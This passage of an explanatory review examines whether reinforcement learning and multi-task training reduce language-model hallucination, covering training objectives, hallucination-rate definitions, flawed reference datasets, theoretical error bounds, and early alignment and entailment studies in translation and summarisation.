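# Do reinforcement learning and multi-task training reduce language model hallucination?

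## What are hallucination, reinforcement learning and multi-task learning?

A language model is a program that produces text one word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word and picks one. A hallucination is a plausible statement in this text that is false or that isn't supported by the source a user gave the model. Readers often miss hallucinations because they are as fluent as true statements.

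Engineers try to reduce hallucination by cleaning the training data, letting the model search for documents, or checking the finished answer. Two older proposals change the training itself. Reinforcement learning scores a model's whole answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists both among the remedies, and suggests that multi-task learning helps because relying on a single dataset may keep a model from learning the real task. The survey was written before chatbots came into wide use, so the question is whether these two methods reduce hallucination in today's models as well as older ones, and when they make it worse.

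### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Ji and colleagues illustrate two kinds of hallucination with a short news text about vaccines. The text reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine had started. A summary that puts the Ebola approval in 2021 contradicts the text, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary states that China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. This claim may well be true, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because the text neither supports it nor rules it out.

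Often there is no source text, so the error can be found only by checking the answer against outside records. In an example from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked about the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. It named Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona.

Faithfulness is agreement with the source text or data that the model received. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful. If a summary instead copies a mistake from the article, it is faithful on that point but not factual. Ji and colleagues distinguish the two terms, though they note that some researchers treat the source as the only "fact", which makes the terms equivalent. A training method that makes summaries more faithful may not improve a model's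 answers to factual questions asked without a source text.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe how "hallucination" began as a term for text unfaithful to a source, then spread to false statements about the world and even to answers that conflict with the user's instructions. They want to narrow it to confident incorrectness, which excludes any answer that openly expresses uncertainty. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 first authors, all but one thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

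Abstention means declining to answer or answering "I don't know". An abstention may be unhelpful, and many tests count it as a failure, but it doesn't give the reader a false statement. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Kim and colleagues also divide wrong answers by whether the model can access the relevant knowledge, which affects what training might achieve. They ask the question again with different wording, instructions and settings for choosing words, but without any hint. If any version produces a correct answer, the knowledge is accessible and the model failed to use it in its first answer. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible, and they expect that only outside information or retraining will help. The labels depend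 on how many versions are tried, although in their experiments the labels stabilized after about ten.

### Training by imitation

A language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, people supply prompts with example answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers token by token.

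The mathematics is the same at both stages. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the words of the reference answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to maximise

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

summed over all the examples. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference word, given the prompt and the correct words before it. Suppose the reference reads "approved in 2019" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sum of the (natural) logarithms is about −1.02. If training lifts the probability of "2019" to 0.8, the sum rises to about −0.55, and the model has become better at reproducing this answer.

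The formula has no term for truth. If the reference contains a falsehood, training makes the model more likely to produce it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that web text contains plenty of fabricated and outdated material. Training also differs from use. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it relies on words it produced itself, some of which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Ji and colleagues warn that errors can build up as the answer grows longer.

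### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answer and then receives a reward, a single number for the answer as a whole. A rule, a program or another model can supply that number. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of the reward r over the answers y that the model would produce. In the second term, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and β controls how strongly this difference is penalized. Rewards are imperfect, so without the penalty, training can push the model towards odd text that scores well without being any better.

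In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its score becomes the reward. Questions with a checkable answer can use a simpler reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the common right-or-wrong version, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Under that rule "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a confident falsehood, though a designer can choose a different rule.

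Many recent systems use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically of similar size, to estimate what reward to expect, so that training can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. GRPO dispenses with that network. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer competes with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

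Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a group has eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation gives advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54. Training then raises the probability of the words in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong answers, with a limit on how strongly one update can push. When the reward comes only at the end, every word in an answer has the same advantage.

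If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With a right-or-wrong reward, this happens when all the model's attempts are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the small standard deviation inflates the advantage when nearly all the rewards in a group are the same. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65.

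*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and a β of 0.04. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These accuracy gains don't show whether the model states fewer falsehoods when it lacks an answer.

*DeepSeekMath* also puts the different training methods into one scheme. Supervised fine-tuning imitates answers from a fixed dataset, making each more likely with equal weight. GRPO takes answers from the current model and weights each by its advantage, which can be negative, so the model also learns from its bad answers. Preference optimisation falls between the two. It trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, without a separate reinforcement learning loop, and its usual form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, the DPO pairs came from the starting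 model, so they did not change during training.

### Multi-task learning

Multi-task learning keeps the imitation objective, in most cases, and adds more things to imitate. Each task has a loss, a number that measures the model's error and that training tries to make small. For a text task the loss is normally the summed log-probability from above with its sign reversed. With n tasks, the total to minimise is

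λ₁L₁(θ, φ₁) + λ₂L₂(θ, φ₂) + … + λₙLₙ(θ, φₙ)

where θ stands for the parameters that all the tasks share, each φ for the parameters that belong to one task alone, and each λ for the weight of a task. The simplest choice is to add the losses up as they are, as *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021) explains, but one can also weight them by importance. Developers often tune the weights by trial, although *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks* (2019) notes that a model can learn them during training.

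Suppose developers are training a model to write summaries. To improve its performance on this main task, they might add an auxiliary task such as entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They give summarisation a weight of 1 and entailment a weight of 0.5. If a change to the shared parameters lowers the summarisation loss by 0.10, perhaps through some quirk of the summary dataset, but raises the entailment loss by 0.30, the total loss rises by 0.05. Training on both tasks therefore discourages a change that training on summarisation alone would encourage. Developers hope multi-task training will work this way, but that depends on the auxiliary task penalising the quirks they want the model to avoid.

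Multi-task learning can penalise useful features. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) explains that sharing information with an unrelated task may hurt performance, which researchers call negative transfer. The paper describes two common arrangements. In hard parameter sharing, the tasks use the same inner layers of the network, but each has its own output layer. In soft parameter sharing, each task has its own model, and a penalty keeps the models' parameters close together. Large language models can go further and share all their parameters, because they can treat almost any task as taking in text and producing text.

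Both proposed remedies are training methods. They change the model's parameters before a user asks a question, and they add no lookup or answer check afterwards. Some multi-task systems also change the architecture. Ji and colleagues discuss one summarisation system under both training methods and architecture, because its designers added an entailment task and also adapted the parts of the network that process the article and generate the summary. If a system like that becomes more faithful, the extra task may not be the only cause. A developer can also combine the two remedies by using reinforcement learning on several tasks at once.

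### What a hallucination rate is a share of

A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by some total, and papers use different totals. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the wrong answers by all the questions, which gives 20%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions, divides them by the questions the model did not get right, which gives 20 out of 40, or 50%. That benchmark also has a category for partly correct answers, which it includes in the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants, likewise leaves correct answers out of the denominator. A third possible rate divides the wrong answers by the questions the model chose to answer, which gives 20 out of 80, or 25%.

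The choice can reverse a conclusion about training. In this invented case, training turns some wrong answers and some abstentions into correct answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| After training | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15% | 60% |

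The user now sees fewer false answers. But the model abstains less often than before on the questions it still can't answer correctly, so a benchmark limited to those questions would correctly show a higher hallucination rate.

Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, which means it gave a wrong answer to about 22% of all the questions. It knew less than GPT-5 but gave fewer false answers because it abstained far more often.

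*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about particular people, places and things, has an even clearer comparison. Its first check is whether a response matches the description of the thing asked about, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both passed it on 38.80% of responses. Their hallucination rates, here as a share of all responses, were 30.00% and 58.67%. Llama's was lower because it abstained more often. But abstaining also leaves questions unanswered, as GPT-oss-20B did with 55.93% of them, and a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

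## Why would training on a single dataset cause factual errors?

In their survey, Ji and colleagues begin their argument that multi-task learning reduces hallucination by claiming that hallucination "may be derived from the reliance of the training process on a single dataset". They make this claim tentatively and without a citation. They then cite systems that added a second task, but no experiment that compared one dataset with several. Earlier in the survey, they trace hallucination to other causes, including flawed reference texts, poor reading of the input and exposure bias. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, look for causes at six stages of development, from data collection to inference.

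The claim could mean several things. The dataset's reference texts may include details that their sources don't, so the model learns to add details. The model may learn a shortcut that works on that dataset instead of learning the task. Or the dataset may cover a narrow range of inputs, so the model has to guess on anything else. Shortcuts and narrow coverage come from a lack of variety, so they are closer to what Ji and colleagues seem to have in mind. Flawed references are a quality problem, which a second dataset may share.

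### References that go beyond their source

WikiBio, a dataset for training models to describe tables in words, pairs the information box of each Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article. Those sentences weren't written to describe the boxes, and Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues found that 62% of the sentences mention something the box doesn't contain (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019).

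One of their examples is Michael Dahlquist, whose table lists his dates and places of birth and death and his occupation, drummer. The reference sentence adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. Under the imitation objective, training raises the probability of "Silkworm" given this table, even though the word never appears in it. No rule leads from the table to the band, so the model can't learn one. But from many such pairs, it can learn that sentences about drummers often name a band. Given another drummer's table, it is then likely to name a band whether or not it has any information about one.

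The usual automatic scores can hide the problem because they measure how many words an output shares with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three possible outputs for Dahlquist's table. A sentence that put him in "the California band Grateful Dead" scored 0.79 on BLEU, a common measure. A sentence that called him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which matches the table, scored 0.73, so a developer who chose between models by BLEU would pick the one that made up the band.

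XSum, a summarisation dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, has the same flaw for a similar reason. Each article's summary is the journalist's introductory sentence, which often includes a first name or a year that the rest of the article lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 500 articles and, for each, took the journalist's summary and one from each of four neural systems trained on XSum. Three annotators marked the words in every summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common.

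By that standard, 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% of the systems' summaries. Extrinsic hallucinations, which are additions that an article neither supports nor rules out, appeared in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries and 63.3% to 71.5% of the systems'. The systems seem to have learned from the journalists' summaries to add such details, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. The journalists' additions were presumably true, though Maynez and colleagues didn't check them, while over 90% of the hallucinations from even the best system were erroneous.

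Imitation explains much less about intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what the article reports. Only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries had one, but 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries did. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, but one system wrote that "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" was the chosen candidate. The systems can't have learned most of these mistakes from the journalists' summaries, which seldom contain them.

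Maynez and colleagues also tested two systems with very similar designs. One began with random parameters and the other with BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text. The system built on BERT was fully faithful in 26.9% of its summaries, compared with 20.7% for the other, so training on text beyond XSum seems to have helped. The comparison can't show whether the variety of that text mattered or only the amount.

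Conversation datasets have the flaw too. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied three datasets in which people chat about a topic with a passage of background knowledge in front of them. Two linguists judged about 200 human responses from each dataset. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same linguists judged about 200 responses from each model. The table gives the share of all responses that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

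| Responses from | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The linguists' count of hallucinations included anything the passage could not verify, even opinions and personal experiences, so these figures don't mean that people state falsehoods in two responses out of three. Such disclosures made up more than half of the human hallucinations in every dataset. Crowdworkers who judged a larger sample of 4,000 human responses from Wizard of Wikipedia found an even higher rate, 74.4%.

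GPT2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people who wrote its training data. With samples this small, gaps of less than about ten points could be chance, so the evidence that DoHA hallucinated more than people is firm only for TopicalChat. CTRL, which was designed to stay close to the passage, hallucinated much less often than people on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42% of its responses there were "uncooperative", and most of those copied large parts of the passage without fitting them to the conversation. Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons why models amplify the hallucinations in their training data, including exposure bias and random word choice, but did not test them.

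The three datasets have almost the same share of hallucinated responses, so pooling them would not fix this flaw. Between 62% and 66.5% of the responses in the combined set would still be hallucinated.

### Hallucination with clean references

Cleaning the references is a more direct remedy. For *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with Wikipedia sentences about tables and had annotators delete every phrase that the table didn't support. One sentence originally began "After winning the German under-23 100 m title" and went on to describe the runner's selection for the 1995 World Championships. The final version reads "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." Deletion changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. The training set has about 120,000 examples.

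Models trained on these references still hallucinated. Human raters judged 93.6% of the references faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the sentences from the two best models. One model wrote that the team Western Province had won a match 17–6, when it had lost by that score. In another sentence, a motorcycle season had eight races instead of six. To get this right, the model would have had to count rows in the table, but it received only the highlighted cells and their headers.

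Divergent references therefore can't be the only cause. But this doesn't refute the single-dataset claim, because ToTTo is a single dataset. The models might have done better if trained on several clean datasets, but Parikh and colleagues didn't test that.

### Shortcuts and narrow coverage

Suppose that nearly all the election reports in a news dataset appeared after the vote, so most of their summaries name a winner. A model could then do well in training by using a shortcut, writing that the politician named most often was elected without working out what the article reports. If the article were about the selection of a candidate, its summary would report a victory that never happened. One of the XSum systems made this kind of error on the Goldsmith article, writing that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor, though nobody has shown that a shortcut was the cause.

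The best evidence that errors depend on the dataset comes from *FEQA* (2020), which compared summarisation models trained on XSum with models trained on CNN/DM, another news dataset. The CNN/DM models stayed close to the wording of the article and were more faithful overall. Their errors more often contradicted the article, while the XSum models more often added unsupported information. These differences could arise because each model learned the regularities of its own dataset, or because XSum's reference summaries diverge from the articles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts.

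Models can learn shortcuts even from varied data such as pre-training text, which comes from a vast number of sources. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) discusses a 2023 study of entailment in which models sometimes relied on whether a statement appeared in their pre-training data instead of on the premise. Given the premise that one company made an offer for another, such a model might judge that the premise implies the first company owns the second, because many web pages report that it does.

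Narrow coverage can cause errors on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model trained only on WikiBio has seen only tables about people. If it gets a table about a ship, it might write that the ship "was born" in the year it was launched.

ToTTo offers a partial test, because Parikh and colleagues divided the test tables by whether their set of column and row headers also occurs in the training data. They also pre-trained the model in two ways, on books alone and on books plus Wikipedia. The raters' faithfulness figures were:

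| Sentences from | Familiar headers | Unfamiliar headers |
|---|---|---|
| References | 96.5% | 91.4% |
| Model pre-trained on books | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| Model pre-trained on books and Wikipedia | 81.1% | 66.6% |

The books model was 4.5 points less faithful on tables with unfamiliar headers. But the references were also 5.1 points less faithful on those tables, so the tables may just be harder to describe. The unfamiliar headers changed the model's wording much more than its faithfulness. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the wording of the references, fell from 52.7 to 34.8.

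The model with Wikipedia in its pre-training lost 14.5 points, and on unfamiliar tables it was significantly less faithful than the books model, even though the wider coverage from an extra source of text should have helped there. This may be because Wikipedia contains the original versions of the test sentences, including the details that the annotators had deleted.

### Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset

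Developers now seldom train a model from scratch on one small dataset. They fine-tune a model that already has a great deal of knowledge from pre-training, so a narrow dataset can also damage that knowledge.

Several experiments have found that training on a single dataset can cause factual errors, and most of them trace the errors to facts that were new to the model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews controlled studies from 2024 and 2025 in which fine-tuning on facts unknown to the base model increased hallucination in both short answers and long texts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) varied the proportion of known and unknown facts in the training data. Training on unknown facts made hallucination much more likely on the same task, with a smaller effect on other tasks. Even a small number of unknown facts markedly increased hallucination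 when they made up all the training data for one type of knowledge. The researchers link this to attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs the words of its input. After the training, the model gave less weight to the important names in a question.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose that interference causes these errors. After they taught a model that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This didn't happen when they gave the invented places code-like names such as Loc_fcfb42, even with many new facts. City-like names seem to share parameters with real cities, so changing one disturbs the others. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage by changing the training, for example by freezing some parameters when the model didn't need to learn new facts.

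*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about new individuals. Accuracy on the individuals from pre-training dropped rapidly, while the models learned about the new ones more slowly. Mixing pre-training data into the fine-tuning data, which is much like adding a second dataset, only partly solved the problem.

A model trained on a narrow dataset may also fail to learn the facts in it. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but retrieved nothing correctly for newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

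These studies partly support the single-dataset claim, since training on one narrow dataset did make models less factual. But the outcome depended on what the dataset contained. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on widely known facts led to higher factual accuracy than fine-tuning on obscure ones. Each model in such a comparison is fine-tuned on one dataset, so the number of datasets can't explain the difference.

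### Why a model errs even on error-free data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, after pre-training alone, a model would produce falsehoods about some kinds of fact even if it had been trained on a very large set of texts with no mistakes.

Their proof links generating a statement to the seemingly simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into a classifier for this task, because it gives every statement a probability. The classifier accepts statements whose probability is above a threshold and rejects the rest. If the probabilities are too poor to separate valid statements from errors, text generated from them must also contain errors.

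The setting is a finite set of plausible statements, each of which belongs either to the valid statements V or to the errors E. All the training text comes from V. The classifier faces a test in which half the statements come from the same distribution as the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Its threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then states that

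err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to statements above the threshold. It measures a weak form of calibration, since it uses only one threshold.

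The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. First, it may accept an error. Each accepted error counts for 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Second, the classifier may reject valid statements because the model gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements below the threshold can account for only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to errors.

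Suppose, for example, that a model is asked for a person's birthday and has no information about them, so it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, because 364 dates are wrong. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, just above that minimum.

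The theorem allows for a model that avoids hallucination by always answering "I don't know". Such a model has a large δ if the training text usually gives an answer, which makes the lower bound uninformative. Pre-training discourages this solution because, if δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the training loss. A model that has finished learning should therefore have a small δ. Later training can make the model abstain more, although Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing.

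### Facts that appear exactly once

Kalai and colleagues then apply the result to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. The bound in their Theorem 3 depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. By contrast, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times.

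The facts in the training data determine the errors because they indicate how much is missing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) connects this idea to the Good–Turing estimator, a statistical method from the mid-20th century. The more items appear only once in a sample, the greater the chance that the next item will be one the sample lacks. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. If another mention is drawn in the same way, there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone who isn't in the dataset. A model trained on that dataset has to guess the person's birthday or abstain.

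The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 20% figure leaves out the correction terms, and these matter when N is small. With δ at zero and a singleton rate of 20%, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples the guarantee rises to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the singleton rate, so the bound isn't far from the best that such a model can do.

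The theorem makes the strong assumptions that correct answers are random and independent of each other, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it fails. The theorem extends an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or the option to abstain.

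*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation by fine-tuning small models on made-up biographies and varying the share of facts that appeared only once, while keeping the sample at 10,000. Hallucination rose roughly in line with that share.

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Books and articles usually appear in several places online, so their singleton rate should be low, yet false references have been a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They illustrate the effect of a poor model with an older design that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", its error rate is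 at least 50%, however much text it trains on.

### What more datasets could fix

More datasets are most likely to help with narrow coverage, if they contain the kinds of input the first one lacks. They could also remove a shortcut that fails in the new data, since following the shortcut would then raise the loss. An added task might do the same. If the datasets share the regularity that the shortcut relies on, the model will keep using it.

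When errors come from divergent references, adding a dataset helps only if its references are cleaner, and ToTTo shows that models still make many errors when trained on clean references. Fine-tuning on a second dataset full of unfamiliar facts could add to the interference that Kaplan and colleagues observed.

Another source can supply a missing fact only if it contains that fact, so no source can supply a birthday that nobody has published. Copying every rare fact into the training data a second time wouldn't help either. It would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but the people missing from the data would still be missing, and the theorem would no longer apply because the examples would not be independent draws.

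An experiment to isolate the effect of relying on a single dataset would have to hold the amount of data fixed. Researchers could train copies of the same model on 100,000 summaries from one source, 50,000 from each of two sources, or 25,000 from each of four. The task would stay the same, and the sources would need similar shares of reference summaries that diverge from their articles and of facts new to the model. Researchers should repeat the single-source run with each source, in case one is unusually good. Human raters would then check the faithfulness of the models' summaries of articles from the training sources and from a source that none of the models had seen.

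We know of no published experiment with this design. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* kept the sample size fixed but varied how often facts were repeated, not how many sources they came from. Parikh and colleagues compared one pre-training source with two, but the second source also added more text, some of which contained the original test sentences.

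## Did adding a second task reduce hallucination in early systems?

Ji and colleagues base their case for multi-task learning on four studies from 2018 to 2021. Two added word alignment to a translation system, one added entailment to a summarisation system, and one trained a question-answering system to mark the evidence for its answers. The results mostly suggest fewer hallucinations, but the evidence is thin. One study didn't measure faithfulness, and in the other three, people judged between 100 and 500 outputs from each system. Only one of the four used a second dataset, so the studies offer little support for the single-dataset claim.

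All four systems have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each word of the source into a vector (a list of numbers). The decoder generates the output, using attention to weigh the source vectors before each word. The designer of a multi-task system must choose which of these parts the extra task will train.

### Word alignment in translation

Word alignment means matching each word of a translation with the source word it translates, such as "house" with "Haus". A model that attends to the right source word as it writes may be less likely to write something that the source doesn't contain.

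Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, added this task to a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A Transformer's decoder has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the source words. They picked one head and trained its weights to match a set of alignments, while the whole network learned to translate. The total loss was the translation loss plus 0.05 times the alignment loss, which is

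−(1/I) Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

Here I is the number of words in the translation, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to source word j for translated word i. Gᵢⱼ is the correct weight, which is 1 if j is word i's only partner. If the head gives "Haus" a weight of 0.5 for "house", that adds about 0.69 to the sum, while a weight of 0.9 adds only 0.11.

The alignments came from the averaged attention of an ordinary translation model or, in the last version, from GIZA++, an older statistical tool. With 5.2 million English–German sentence pairs as training data, the results for German to English were:

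| Model | Alignment error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 66.8% | 33.1 |
| With the alignment task | 31.1% | 33.1 |
| Alignment head also sees the full translation | 21.2% | 33.2 |
| Full translation and GIZA++ alignments | 17.5% | 33.1 |

The model became much better at alignment, but its translations scored the same. This was a success for Garg and colleagues, who wanted alignments for purposes such as carrying hyperlinks over into a translated page. They didn't measure hallucination. They calculated the alignment error on about 500 sentences with existing human translations, so that measurement doesn't show where the head attends when the model makes its own mistakes. In the last two versions, the head also takes as input the word it is aligning, which isn't available while the model is generating that word.

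Ji and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as improving alignment "and thus faithfulness". Another survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), lists it among attempts to improve translation accuracy, but the BLEU scores don't show that accuracy improved either.

Weng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Enhancing Faithfulness for Neural Machine Translation*, did set out to reduce unfaithful translations. In each round of training, their model translated a sample of its own training sentences. A program then looked for phrases in the reference translation that were missing from the model's version, and traced them back to the source words. Three extra tasks concentrated on these fragments:

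- The encoder had to predict the mistranslated source words from the rest of the sentence, with those words hidden.
- Two attention heads in each decoder layer learned the alignments of the mistranslated words.
- The decoder incurred a penalty unless it gave the correct word a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the word it had produced instead.

The penalty in the decoder's task is max(0, 0.2 − P(correct) + P(wrong)). If the correct word has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.4, the penalty is 0.3. Each extra loss has a weight of 0.3 in the total loss.

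With multi-task training, BLEU rose from 24.41 to 25.47 for Chinese to English, from 27.37 to 28.25 for English to German, and from 32.23 to 33.43 for English to Romanian. In translating one Chinese sentence about self-defence, the ordinary model wrote that a method "will teach you how to lose", the opposite of the source's meaning, while the multi-task model wrote "how to turn the tables".

Weng and colleagues also trained English–German models with only some of the extra tasks. Alignment, the task for which Ji and colleagues cite the study, helped least:

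| Extra tasks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.37 |
| Alignment only | 27.70 |
| Decoder penalty only | 27.89 |
| Hidden source words only | 28.00 |
| Hidden words and decoder penalty | 28.10 |
| All three | 28.25 |

These are gains in translation quality, and any link to hallucination is indirect. BLEU can rise because a model chooses better synonyms. The share of reference phrases that the model translated correctly also rose, from 70.2% to 79.8%, but this measure doesn't count phrases that the model made up. In 2023, *Improving Translation Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Augmenting Instructions* noted that there was still no widely used toolkit for measuring faithfulness word by word.

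### Entailment in summarisation

In *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained a system to shorten single news sentences. Their main dataset, Gigaword, has about 3.8 million pairs of sentences and summaries. The auxiliary task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, using a separate dataset of labelled sentence pairs. The two tasks shared the encoder, but each had its own output network. Training alternated between the tasks, with ten small batches of entailment examples after every 100 of summarisation examples. This ratio, rather than a weight in a combined loss, set how much each task influenced training.

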